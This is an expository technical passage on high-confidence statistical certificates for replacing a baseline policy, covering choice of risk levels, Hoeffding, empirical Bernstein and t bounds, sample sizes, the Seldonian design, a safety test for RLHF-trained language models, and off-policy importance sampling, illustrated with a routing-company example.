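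Their own proposal replaces a yes-or-no approval with a licence to earn an amount that grows with the evidence. The regulator sets the scale so that a bad product earns on average at most C, the cost of the trial. If developers can choose among all such contracts, a developer who can earn at most R picks one that pays either R or nothing. This amounts to an ordinary test at level C/R, which is Tetenov's ratio. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contracts to evidence that accumulates over time.

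The routing company could use this rule with an outside vendor. If the vendor pays $20,000 for each test and would make $400,000 from the contract, δ should be below 0.05. For a $2 million contract, it should be below 0.01. The rule is less useful for the company's own candidates, because the engineers who train them may not know which ones are bad. It is also impractical when tests are nearly free. If an engineer can test another router for $5 of computing time and earns a $5,000 bonus for each certificate, only a δ below 0.001 would deter them. The company would do better to limit the number of tests or stop paying the bonus.

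Deterrence can also drive away good candidates. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) points out that the regulator sees data only from companies that apply, so its actual error rate depends on what companies know and how much risk they will bear. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), the regulator knows the distribution of product quality and picks the threshold that minimises a weighted combination of false acceptances and false rejections, instead of aiming for complete deterrence.

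### The case against fixed error rates

Some economists would drop δ altogether. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) restates objections that Manski and Tetenov raised in 2016. One is that hypothesis-testing theory gives no reason for its customary error rates. Manski and Tetenov prefer to minimise regret, the gap between a decision's outcome and that of the best available option. Since nobody knows the true effects, they choose the rule whose largest expected regret is smallest. In *Treatment Choice With Trial Data* (2019), Manski argues that statistical decision theory should replace hypothesis tests for choosing treatments.

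With two options and symmetric losses, this means picking whichever did better in the data, by however little. That is equivalent to a test with δ = 0.5 and ζ = 0. *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* compares this rule with rules based on tests, using the designs of actual COVID-19 trials, and finds that picking the better performer comes much closer to the best possible results.

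The table applies three rules to the routing company's 2,000 requests, with figures in successful requests per 1,000. The middle columns give the largest expected regret from accepting a worse router and from rejecting a better one. The last two columns give the average gain per candidate tested when bad candidates are one point worse than the baseline and good ones are 0.84 points better.

| Rule | Regret from accepting | Regret from rejecting | Gain if 80% are bad | Gain if 50% are bad |
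|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any measured gain | 1.9 | 1.9 | −0.2 | +2.3 |
| δ = 0.05, ζ = 0.01 | 0.6 | 4.5 | +0.4 | +1.8 |
| δ = 0.05, ζ = 0 | 0.09 | 9.4 | +0.3 | +0.7 |

With the conventional test in the bottom row, the largest regret from missing an improvement is about 100 times the largest regret from accepting a worse router. Tetenov calculates that a 5% test minimises the largest weighted regret only if the user weights losses from false acceptance 102 times as heavily as losses from false rejection. For a 1% test the factor is 970. If the factor is three, a 34% test minimises the largest weighted regret.

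Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, objects to significance thresholds on Bayesian grounds. In his example, a company can adopt an innovation for $10,000. Before any experiment, it expects a benefit of zero, with a standard deviation of $100,000. If the experiment's standard error is also $100,000, the company should halve the estimated benefit, and so adopt the innovation when the estimate is above $20,000. This cut-off is 0.2 standard errors above zero, which corresponds to a test at the 42% significance level. If the standard error is $10,000, the cut-off is $10,100, which corresponds to the 16% level. The right significance level changes with the precision of the data, even when the costs are the same.

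Tetenov, who helped make the case for regret, also made the main argument against it. A rule that treats the old and the new alike approves half of all proposals that make no difference, which encourages people to submit more of them. Bad proposals are also much easier to produce than good ones. The last two columns of the table show the effect of having more bad candidates. If half the candidates are bad, accepting any measured gain works best. If 80% are bad, that rule makes things worse on average, while the company's rule still produces a gain.

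The regret rule also does not provide a certificate, because it minimises an expected loss without limiting how often it accepts a worse policy. That may suit a company choosing between two routers it can easily swap, but not a hospital that has to assure patients or a regulator that the new policy is very unlikely to be much worse. A user who objects only that conventional tests are too cautious can raise δ or ζ and still have a guarantee.

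### When δ is a tuning knob

Most users choose a δ of 0.05, as Thomas and colleagues did in their 2015 experiments. Others try several values and keep the one that works best. Laroche and colleagues did this in their SPIBB benchmark for a competing frequentist method from 2015, testing ten values of δ between 0.1 and 1 on a small gridworld. A δ of 1 produced the best average performance but was very unsafe on small datasets. They chose 0.9 as the best compromise and noted that this left a confidence of only 0.1.

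The method computes its "lower bound" by subtracting a multiple of the standard error from the candidate's estimated return. With plenty of data, the multiple is 1.64 at δ = 0.05 and zero at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.9 it is −1.28, which puts the bound above the estimate, so the bound is no longer cautious and the method favours candidates with noisier estimates.

Laroche and colleagues also tuned a method that penalises actions the dataset rarely contains. With δ = 0.1, the theory required a penalty of 100/√N, where N is the number of times the action appears. The penalty that scored best was 0.003/√N, about 33,000 times smaller.

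Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, likewise used δ = 1 for three variants of SPIBB in their main comparison. They say they chose these settings for performance alone. They also ran a separate experiment with settings that made the guarantees meaningful, which took far more data. A guarantee at δ = 1 holds only with probability at least zero. The algorithm can still behave cautiously, because δ often appears inside a logarithm. In the original SPIBB bound, applied to one of Scholl and colleagues' test problems with 25 states and 5 actions, moving δ from 0.05 to 1 shrinks the permitted loss by only about 6%.

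Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, varied δ from 0.1 to 0.00001 in a method that learns to rank search results from clicks. The method penalizes departures from the current ranking policy with a weight proportional to √((1 − δ)/δ), which rises from 3 to 316 as δ falls. With Gupta's new penalty, lower values of δ kept the learned policy closer to the current one, and the change from 0.0001 to 0.00001 made little difference. With an older penalty, lower values made performance considerably worse, which Gupta attributes to noise in estimating the current policy from its logs.

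The same small δ protected users in one method and hurt them in the other. Even the new method performed worse than the current policy until it had roughly 125 to 400 interactions, depending on the dataset. Gupta averaged ten runs per setting, which is enough to show how the penalty affects typical performance, but directly checking a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would take hundreds of thousands of runs.

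Tuning δ is a reasonable way to improve an algorithm's performance, but the value that performs best should not be read as a risk level. The researchers who tuned δ could also compute each policy's true performance in a simulator, which a user with a finite dataset cannot do. If the routing company instead tunes δ on the certificate itself, testing at 0.01, then at 0.05 if that fails, and then at 0.10, its real risk level is 0.10, whichever number it reports. The company can tune any setting during training, as long as it then tests the finished candidate on fresh data at a δ it chose beforehand.

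### Dividing the risk among several constraints

A certificate may depend on several bounds, each of which can be wrong. The user may have to divide δ among them, depending on how an error in one bound could lead to a wrong certificate. If the candidate must pass every test, as with several objectives, each test can use the full δ.

Suppose instead that the routing company tests its candidate separately in five languages and deploys it wherever it passes. If the candidate is unacceptable in all five and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one test wrongly passes it is up to 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. Testing each language at 0.01 instead of 0.05 keeps this chance to at most 0.05, even if the tests are not independent, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. However, each bound becomes 41% wider, so the company needs about twice as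 much data per language to get the same precision.

Splitting the risk level equally between the two bounds is usually good enough, though an unequal split can give a slightly tighter result. Suppose the company bounds its two routers separately, with 20,000 requests for the baseline and 2,000 for the candidate. Giving each bound 0.025 puts the lower bound on the gain 2.24 points below the estimate. Giving 0.04 to the candidate, whose estimate is noisier, and 0.01 to the baseline reduces the gap to 2.16 points.

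*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed advice for a policy that must handle many tasks, such as controlling simulated robots of different sizes and weights. The method samples n tasks, runs the policy many times on each, and computes a lower bound on its performance for each. It then certifies, with confidence 1 − δ, that the policy will reach a required level on at least a certain share of new tasks. The certificate could be wrong because the bounds on individual tasks are wrong or because the sampled tasks are unrepresentative, and δ has to cover both possibilities.

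They advise users to fix δ first, according to how reliable the certificate must be, and then β, the risk that any one task's bound is wrong. For n tasks, β should be no more than about δ/n, and users should set it before seeing the results. Many bounds widen slowly as β shrinks, because their width grows only with the square root of ln(1/β). With δ = 0.01 and 200 tasks, setting β to δ/200 makes such a bound 47% wider than it would be at β = 0.01.

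A third number, K, sets how many of the task bounds must hold at once. Users may choose K after seeing the results, because the proof already divides δ among all n + 1 possible values. Schnitzer and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and β = 0.0001 in their experiments. On a grid-world problem with 200 tasks, this β was twice the recommended value, and the chance that all 200 bounds would hold was 98%, short of the 99% they wanted. Allowing two of the bounds to be wrong removes this shortfall. By their formula, if all 200 of a policy's lower bounds reach the required level, the certificate then covers about 93% of new tasks.

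## Testing on fresh data and working out how much is needed

The routing company can run its candidate on real requests before deploying it, which is the simplest setting for a certificate. It compares the two routers on each request, as before, and subtracts a margin for chance from the measured gain. This gives a lower bound on the true gain, and the candidate passes if the bound is at least −ζ.

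The measured gain is 0.02, or two points. With ζ = 0, whether the candidate passes depends on which formula the company uses for the margin.

### From a measured gain to a lower bound

Hoeffding's inequality makes the fewest assumptions. The test cases have to be independent draws from the conditions the policy will face, and every difference has to lie in a known interval of width w. The probability that the average of n differences overshoots its true value by t or more is then at most exp(−2nt²/w²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

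margin = w × √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

The difference between the routers on a single request is −1, 0 or 1, so w = 2. With δ = 0.05 and n = 2,000, the margin is 0.055 and the lower bound is −0.035. The company could certify only that the new router loses no more than 3.5 points.

The margin is this wide because it depends on the data only through n. It has to hold even if the routers disagree on every request, when the differences could have a standard deviation of 1. The company's routers agree on three-quarters of requests, and the standard deviation is about 0.5. For a router no better than the baseline, Hoeffding's inequality therefore allows up to a 67% chance of a measured two-point gain, while the normal approximation puts that chance below 4%. *DC-Ada* (Alqithami, 2026) uses the same inequality to put an upper limit on how often a team of robots adopts a useless change to its sensor processing.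 The limit falls as the robots make more trial runs or require a larger measured gain. In the paper's main experiments, each comparison used one pair of runs and accepted any gain, so the limit is 1 and gives no protection.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, tighten the margin by measuring the spread of the data. They start from Bennett's inequality, which uses the true standard deviation σ:

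margin = σ × √( 2 ln(1/δ) / n ) + w ln(1/δ) / 3n

With σ = 0.5 this would give the routing company a lower bound of −0.008, enough for a certificate at ζ = 0.01. But nobody knows σ. Maurer and Pontil therefore prove a limit on how far the sample standard deviation s can fall below the true one. Half of δ covers an error in that limit and half covers an error in Bennett's inequality, so 1/δ becomes 2/δ. After some simplification the result is the empirical Bernstein bound:

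margin = s × √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7w ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

For the routing data the two terms are 0.030 and 0.009, and the lower bound is −0.019. The improvement over Hoeffding is larger when the two policies seldom differ. If the routers had disagreed on only 100 of the 2,000 requests, with the same net gain of 40, the empirical Bernstein bound would be −0.002 and the Hoeffding bound would still be −0.035. With few cases, however, the second term is large, and at a standard deviation of 0.5 Hoeffding gives the better bound below about 250 cases.

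Student's t gives the narrowest margin of the three:

margin = t × s / √n

where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, about 1.65 here. The margin is 0.018 and the lower bound is +0.002. The price is an extra assumption, that the average of the differences follows a normal distribution. The central limit theorem makes this roughly true for large n, but it doesn't say how large n has to be.

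| Lower bound on the gain | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −0.035 | −0.048 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −0.019 | −0.029 |
| Student's t | +0.002 | −0.006 |

The same 270 wins and 230 losses pass with Student's t bound at δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0. At δ = 0.01, they fail with the t bound at ζ = 0 but pass at the company's chosen tolerance of ζ = 0.01. With the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds, they fail at both tolerances and both risk levels.

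### When the t bound is safe to use

The t bound is unreliable when losses are rare. Suppose a candidate copies the baseline except that it fails one request in every 1,000 that the baseline would have handled. It is slightly worse, so at ζ = 0 it should not pass. If the company tests it on 500 requests, there is a 61% chance that none of these failures turns up. Every difference is then zero, so s and the t bound are both zero and the candidate passes. The false acceptance rate is therefore 61% instead of 5%, and with 2,000 requests it would still be 14%. The last term of the empirical Bernstein bound does not depend on s, so after 500 differences of zero the bound is −0.034 and the candidate does not pass.

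The loss in this example is within the company's actual tolerance of 0.01, but it would exceed that tolerance if each of those rare failures did a hundred times as much damage as an ordinary one.

Rare large gains have the opposite effect. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues computed 95% lower bounds for data with a long upper tail in 100,000 trials, with sample sizes from 20 to 2,000. The t bound was wrong less than 5% of the time in small samples, and its error rate approached 5% in large ones. A bootstrap bound, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies, was wrong close to 5% of the time at all sample sizes. A bound similar in form to Maurer and Pontil's was never wrong, so it was far more cautious than a 95% bound needs to be. These results support using the t bound for data with rare large gains, but not for data with rare large losses.

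For the routing data, the sign test, an exact binomial calculation, can check the t bound at ζ = 0 without assuming normality. If the candidate were no better than the baseline, it would win each of the 500 disagreements with a probability of at most one half, and the chance of 270 or more wins would be at most about 4%. The candidate therefore passes at δ = 0.05. The Hoeffding and Bernstein margins are wide because they must cover every possible distribution in the interval, although the company's rewards can take only two values. The sign test works only for simple paired outcomes like these and, in this form, only at ζ = 0.

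Thomas and colleagues (2019) call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as exact normality. They advise researchers to state such assumptions openly, and argue against relabelling the algorithm as fully Seldonian by declaring that it applies only where the assumption holds. A company should choose its bound before the test, based on what it knows about how large and how rare the losses can be. If it tries several bounds and reports the one that passes, it is in effect using the least cautious of them.

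### How many test cases

The company can also run the calculation backwards, before collecting any data, to find out how many requests it needs. Let Δ be the candidate's true gain. Under the normal approximation, the number of cases needed is

n = ( (z₁ + z₂) × σ / (Δ + ζ) )²

where z₁ is the normal quantile for the confidence 1 − δ (1.645 at δ = 0.05) and z₂ is the quantile for the power (0.84 for 80%). The table assumes a true gain of 0.02, a standard deviation of 0.5 and 80% power.

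| δ | ζ | Student's t | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 3,900 | 9,600 | 20,600 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 6,300 | 12,800 | 29,900 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1,700 | 4,600 | 9,100 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2,800 | 6,200 | 13,300 |

The number of requests needed grows slowly as δ falls, roughly in proportion to ln(1/δ). With the t bound, ζ = 0 and a true gain of 0.02, the company needs 6,300 requests at δ = 0.01, about 9,700 at 0.001 and about 13,000 at 0.0001, so each tenfold cut in the risk adds roughly 3,400. The number grows much faster as the true gain gets closer to −ζ, because it is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. At δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0, the company needs 3,900 requests if the true gain is 0.02, 15,500 if it is 0.01 and 62,000 if it is 0.005.

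A company should choose its tolerance ζ before raising the risk level δ to save data. If it insists on ζ = 0 when it could accept 10 extra failures per 1,000, it more than doubles the data it needs. If the consequences justify ζ = 0.01, it could set a much stricter δ of 0.001 and need about 4,300 requests, hardly more than it needs for δ = 0.05 at ζ = 0.

The amount of data needed also depends on the spread of the differences. With success-or-failure rewards, σ² is close to the share of requests on which the two routers disagree, so the number of requests needed is nearly proportional to that share. If the routers disagreed on 5% of requests instead of 25%, certifying a true gain of 0.02 at δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0 would take about 770 requests instead of 3,900. A candidate that departs from the baseline only with good reason therefore takes far fewer requests to certify than one with the same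 gain that also makes many pointless changes. Without pairing, the company would need about 4,800 requests for each router.

Any such plan depends on Δ, which the company does not know. An estimate from the training data tends to be too high, because training selects policies that look good on those data partly by chance. Suppose the company plans for a gain of 0.02 and the true gain is 0.01. The power then drops from 80% to 34% with 3,900 requests at ζ = 0, and to about 50% with 1,700 requests at ζ = 0.01. It is safer to plan for the smallest gain that would make the replacement worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that the company fixes the number of requests in advance and tests once, rather than adding requests until the candidate passes.

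### Why the test cases have to be fresh

All three bounds apply to a candidate that the company chose without looking at the test cases. Suppose the company instead trains 100 routers, runs them all on the same 2,000 requests and keeps the best. If none is truly better than the baseline and their errors are independent, the best will show a gain of about 2.8 points by luck alone, which is more than the actual candidate's two points.

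Thomas and colleagues described the simplest version of the problem in 2015. If an algorithm tests two policies on the same data and returns whichever passes, its chance of returning a bad one can be as high as 2δ. Their 2019 paper extends this to any number of policies. An algorithm that searches a set and accepts any policy the data seem to support can err with a probability as high as δ times the size of the set, up to 1. A neural network has so many possible settings that this limit is useless. Alqithami's robots have the same problem on a small scale, because they pick the best of eight adjustments and judge it on the same runs they used to pick it. The published limit on false acceptances applies to one fixed adjustment, so it does not cover this selection.

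The same problem arises when a team chooses among versions of a language model. *StepCOPS* (2026) points out that teams often compare checkpoints, prompts and settings on one sample and pick the winner, which can invalidate a bound designed for a fixed candidate. It instead uses one sample to propose a performance floor for each version and a fresh sample to test those floors.

### The Seldonian design

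The 2019 framework of Thomas and colleagues allows many algorithms, but most of those built so far share one design. The algorithm splits the data into two parts and uses one, the candidate data, to choose a single candidate by any method. It then computes a bound for that candidate on the other part, the safety data, and depending on the bound returns either the candidate or "no solution found". The error rate stays at or below δ however the candidate is chosen, as long as the choice does not use the safety data and the bound is valid.

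A careless choice does cost power, so candidate selection tries to predict the outcome of the safety test. In UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial version of the method, the algorithm looks for the best performer among candidates that meet a stricter form of the test on the candidate data. For a certificate of improvement the condition would be

mean gain on candidate data − 2 × t × s / √(size of safety data) ≥ −ζ

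The formula uses the size of the safety data because that size sets the margin in the real test. The tutorial calls the factor of 2 "a hack" to offset overconfidence. In UMass Amherst's *Candidate Selection*, the search enforces the condition by giving any candidate predicted to fail a score of −100,000 or lower. The score drops further as the predicted shortfall grows, so the search moves toward candidates that should pass.

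The doubling matters most when performance and safety conflict, because the search then chooses a candidate that only just meets the condition. Suppose 40% of the data go to selection. Without the doubling, such a candidate would pass the real test only about half the time, even if the search did not overfit. With it, the candidate passes about 85% of the time at δ = 0.05 and 79% at δ = 0.1. More data do not raise these figures, because all the margins shrink together and the search chooses a candidate closer to the limit. In UMass Amherst's experiment, the algorithm had to keep its prediction error above a set level while trying to reduce it. The share of runs that returned a solution rose with more data, then levelled off at around 80%. This conflict does not arise when the certificate covers the same return that the algorithm is maximising, so more data bring the power close to 100% if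 the candidate's true gain is above −ζ.

Thomas and colleagues tested the design on several problems in 2019. In one, algorithms predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference in average error between the two groups within 0.05, with approximately 95% confidence. A simulated diabetes experiment was closer to a certificate of improvement. The algorithm adjusted a patient's insulin doses and had to avoid increasing low blood sugar compared with the initial policy. Across 200 trials it never increased low blood sugar, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar.

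A Seldonian test can accept or reject a candidate but cannot repair it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead filters the outputs of an unsafe model so that its expected risk stays below a limit. It describes high-probability guarantees as more conservative than guarantees on expected risk but more protective against the worst outcomes, and finds neither kind better in every respect.

### How to divide the data

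Using more data to select a candidate policy generally produces a better candidate, and using more data in the safety test makes the candidate more likely to pass. The 2015 algorithm used a fifth of its data to select a candidate and the rest to test it. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* uses 40% for selection and 60% for the test, but calls this split arbitrary and says the best one is an open question. The Seldonian ML toolkit uses the same 40/60 split in its example.

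The trade-off depends on how quickly the candidate improves with data. Suppose the routing company has 5,000 requests, and training on m of them produces a candidate with a true gain of 3 − 60/√m points. The table shows the results of different splits between training and testing at δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.01. In the last column, a failed test counts as a gain of zero because the company keeps the baseline.

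| Training requests | Test requests | Candidate's true gain (points) | Power | Average gain delivered (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 1.1 | 84% | 0.9 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 1.7 | 90% | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 1.9 | 83% | 1.6 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 2.1 | 61% | 1.3 |

The company is most likely to get a certificate if it trains on 2,000 requests, but it gains slightly more on average with 3,000. The difference is small, so anything near an even split works well under this learning curve. If the candidate already exists, for example because a vendor supplied it, all the data should go to the test.

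With very little data, the larger danger is that the search will overfit and propose a candidate that looks excellent and then fails. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues reduced this risk by limiting how far the candidate could move from the baseline. Their candidate mixed the new policy, with weight α, and the baseline, with weight 1 − α, and the algorithm chose α by cross-validation within the training data. On the mountain car problem, this reduced the number of trajectories needed by the most cautious version from 900 to 400.

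### A language model with a safety test

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian design to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model is trained to score well under the reward model. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, separated helpfulness from harmlessness and trained the model to be helpful while keeping its average harm score below a limit. The new method, HC-RLHF, adds a guarantee that the finished model meets the limit, which Safe RLHF did not offer.

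The harm score comes from a cost model C, trained on pairs of responses in which people marked the more harmful one. It fits

Pr( response A is more harmful than response B ) = 1 / (1 + exp(C(B) − C(A)))

so a higher cost means a more harmful response. Chittepu and colleagues write the cost limit as τ, but it is an absolute limit on harm and not a required gain.

During training, the model maximises helpfulness subject to a pessimistic constraint:

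average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ limit

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n_s

Here B is the number of responses in a training batch, n_s is the number of cases in the later safety test, and each t is the corresponding Student quantile at 1 − δ. Chittepu and colleagues chose the multipliers 4 and 2 because they balanced safety and helpfulness well. Training enforces the constraint through a penalty whose weight increases while the model violates it. After training, the model answers held-out prompts, and the safety test computes a t upper bound on its average cost. The algorithm returns the model if the bound is below the limit and "no solution found" otherwise.

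The pessimistic constraint used in training is much stricter than the safety test. With δ = 0.1, 4,000 safety cases and a batch of 128 responses, K is about 0.5, so the constraint requires the average cost to be about half a standard deviation below the limit. The test requires a margin of only about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. A model that meets the constraint should therefore pass the test easily, but it may be less helpful.

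Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, with δ = 0.1. To measure the error rate, they ran 30 trials on the smallest, each with 1,000 resampled training examples and a cost limit of 0. All 30 candidates passed the safety test and were returned, and none was unsafe on a large held-out dataset.

If the trials were independent, zero failures in 30 would put the true failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just inside the promised 10%. But resampled datasets overlap, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. The experiment is also weak evidence that the safety test works, because there were no bad candidates to reject and the same 30 safe models would have been produced without it. A more informative trial would use a limit that a good share of candidates violate and count how many of those pass the test.

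In a separate experiment on LLaMA3.2-3B, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 safety cases, Chittepu and colleagues tried stricter cost limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Safe RLHF met the first three and missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. They did only one run at each limit, so the results show that the stricter training can work but not how often it does.

The added caution did not appear to make the models less helpful. With gpt-4o-mini as judge on 100 prompts, HC-RLHF's version of LLaMA3.2-3B beat Safe RLHF's on helpfulness 55 times and lost 30. On harmlessness it won 46 times and lost 29, which would pass the sign test at δ = 0.05 but not at 0.01. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar.

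The proof covers the average cost, assuming that the sample average is normally distributed and that users' prompts follow the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues also give a Hoeffding version that drops the normality assumption but requires a known range for the cost. A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still produce some harmful responses. In their comparisons, the cost model classified 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's responses as safe, but that model is only a learned proxy for harm.

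The guarantee also differs from a certificate of improvement because it compares the model with a fixed limit instead of a baseline. If the test fails, the user may go back to the original model, which may not meet the limit either. The limit is also hard to interpret because the cost model learns only from differences between responses. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the human judgments equally well, so a limit of 0 has no fixed meaning. Both problems would disappear if the test ran the new and old models on the same prompts and bounded the difference in cost. The arbitrary constant would cancel, and the old model would be a valid fallback by definition.

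## Certifying a candidate from the baseline's logged data

Testing the candidate on fresh data requires running it. A hospital cannot treat patients with an unproven policy just to test it, and the routing company may not want an untried router handling real requests. But both have a log of what the baseline did and how each case turned out. Off-policy evaluation uses such a log to estimate how a different policy would have performed, and high-confidence off-policy evaluation turns that estimate into a lower bound.

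### Reweighting the log

The log contains too many runs with the baseline's usual actions and too few with the candidate's. Importance sampling corrects the proportions by giving each run a weight. With τ for a trajectory and R(τ) for its return, summing over all possible trajectories gives

ρ(π) = Σ Pr(τ | π) R(τ) = Σ Pr(τ | π_b) × [ Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | π_b) ] × R(τ)

The right-hand side is an average over runs of the baseline, so the log can estimate it. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The environment's part is the same under both policies and cancels, which leaves the importance weight

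W = product over all steps of π(action | state) / π_b(action | state)

The importance-weighted return of a run is W × R. Computing it requires the probabilities with which each policy takes the logged actions, but no knowledge of the environment.

Suppose the company has just two routes. The baseline sends each request to route A with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2, and the candidate uses 0.4 and 0.6. Unknown to the company, A succeeds on 79% of requests and B on 84%, so the baseline's true success rate is 80% and the candidate's is 82%. A typical log of 2,000 requests looks like this:

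| Route | Requests | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,600 | 1,264 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 632 |
| B | 400 | 336 | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 1,008 |

The weighted successes add up to 1,640 out of 2,000, so the candidate's estimated success rate is 82%, even though it never handled a request. The counts in a real log would differ from these by chance, but the errors average to zero over many logs, so the estimate is unbiased.

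This fails if the candidate sometimes takes an action that the baseline never takes. The log then has no runs with that action to reweight, and the estimate in effect counts their returns as zero. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) scales all returns to lie between 0 and 1, so the missing runs can only make the estimate too low on average, and a lower bound stays valid. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that if rewards can be negative, the user must shift and rescale them before applying the bound. If the baseline always makes the same choice in a given state, the log has no data on other choices there, so a company that expects to replace its router should let the old one vary its choices a little.

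Reweighting also adds noise. The candidate's gain is the average of (W − 1)R, whose standard deviation per request is 0.91 in this example, compared with 0.5 for the paired test on fresh requests. With 2,000 logged requests, the t lower bound on the gain is about −1.4 points, so the candidate fails at ζ = 0.01. For an 80% chance of passing, the candidate would need about 5,700 logged requests or 1,700 fresh ones.

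### Long runs and distant candidates

The noise becomes much worse when a run contains many decisions, because the weights multiply. Suppose each request needs ten routing decisions in a row, with the same probabilities each time. A typical run uses route A eight times and B twice, and its weight is 0.5⁸ × 3² = 0.035. A run that uses B every time has a weight of 59,049 and occurs about once in ten million runs. Most logs contain no such run and give an estimate that is too low, while the few that contain one give an estimate that is far too high.

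The average squared weight measures this. For one decision it is 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 3² = 2, and for H decisions it is 2 to the power H. Dividing the number of logged runs by this average gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of runs of the candidate that would give as much information. The table shows effective sample sizes for 2,000 logged runs and candidates at different distances from the baseline, which uses route B 20% of the time.

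| Candidate's use of route B | 1 decision | 10 decisions | 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,970 | 1,710 | 1,470 |
| 40% | 1,600 | 215 | 23 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 2 | under 1 |
| 100% | 400 | under 1 | under 1 |

The variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of decisions even when the baseline tries every action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) considers a baseline that picks its actions uniformly at random and a candidate that is deterministic. Even a moderately large log should then contain enough information to evaluate any policy, but with two actions, only about one run in a million matches the candidate through 20 decisions. Importance sampling ignores the useful parts of all the other runs. A method that estimates the environment step by step can use them, but its certificate then depends on the estimated model.

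### Clipping the largest weights

The margins of Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound grow with the range of the data, and importance weights make that range very large. Thomas and colleagues generated 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps on a simplified version of the mountain car problem. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible one was more than a billion. Although performance in this problem lies between 0 and 1, the Hoeffding lower bound was −5,831,000 and the empirical Bernstein lower bound was −129,703.

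They chose a threshold c and replaced every weighted return above c with c. This cannot raise the true average, so a lower bound on the clipped average is also a lower bound on the original one. The clipped values lie between 0 and c, so the empirical Bernstein bound applies to them with w = c instead of more than a billion. On the mountain car data, the resulting lower bound was 0.154, close to the average of 0.191.

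Clipping introduces a bias that more data do not remove while c stays fixed. In the two-route example with one decision, a success on route B has a weighted return of 3. Clipping at 2 would lower the estimated success rate from 82% to 65%, and the candidate would never pass. Setting c too high widens the margin. The best value for the mountain car data was about 100. The data used to choose c must be separate from the data used to compute the bound, so the method uses a twentieth of the trajectories to choose c and the rest to compute the bound.

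The bias from clipping is harmless only because it makes the candidate look worse. Clipping the baseline's returns as well would make the baseline look worse, which would make the candidate easier to certify. To bound the gain directly, a user can add 1 to (W − 1)R, which makes it non-negative when returns lie between 0 and 1, then clip the result and subtract 1 at the end.

Thomas and colleagues also tried the bound on an advertising problem, using a simulator trained on data from a large company's website. The policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor. The baseline averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the candidate 0.086, about 12% more. Certifying any improvement at δ = 0.05 took 2 million simulated visitors, perhaps a week or two of traffic for that website.

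### The t-test and the BCa bootstrap

Student's t needs no threshold and usually gives a higher bound, but it assumes normality, which is doubtful for weighted returns. Most samples contain none of the rare large values, so the average tends to be too low and the t bound is usually too cautious, but this is not guaranteed.

The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average from the data. It draws n values with replacement from the n weighted returns, takes their average, and repeats this 2,000 times. The simplest version uses the 5th percentile of these averages as a 95% lower bound. The BCa bootstrap, short for "bias-corrected and accelerated", uses a different percentile:

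Φ( z₀ − (z − z₀) / (1 + a(z − z₀)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 at δ = 0.05. The correction z₀ is positive when more than half of the resampled averages fall below the original one. The acceleration a reflects how lopsided the data are. If z₀ and a are both 0.05, the bound is the 7.7th percentile instead of the 5th, so it is less cautious.

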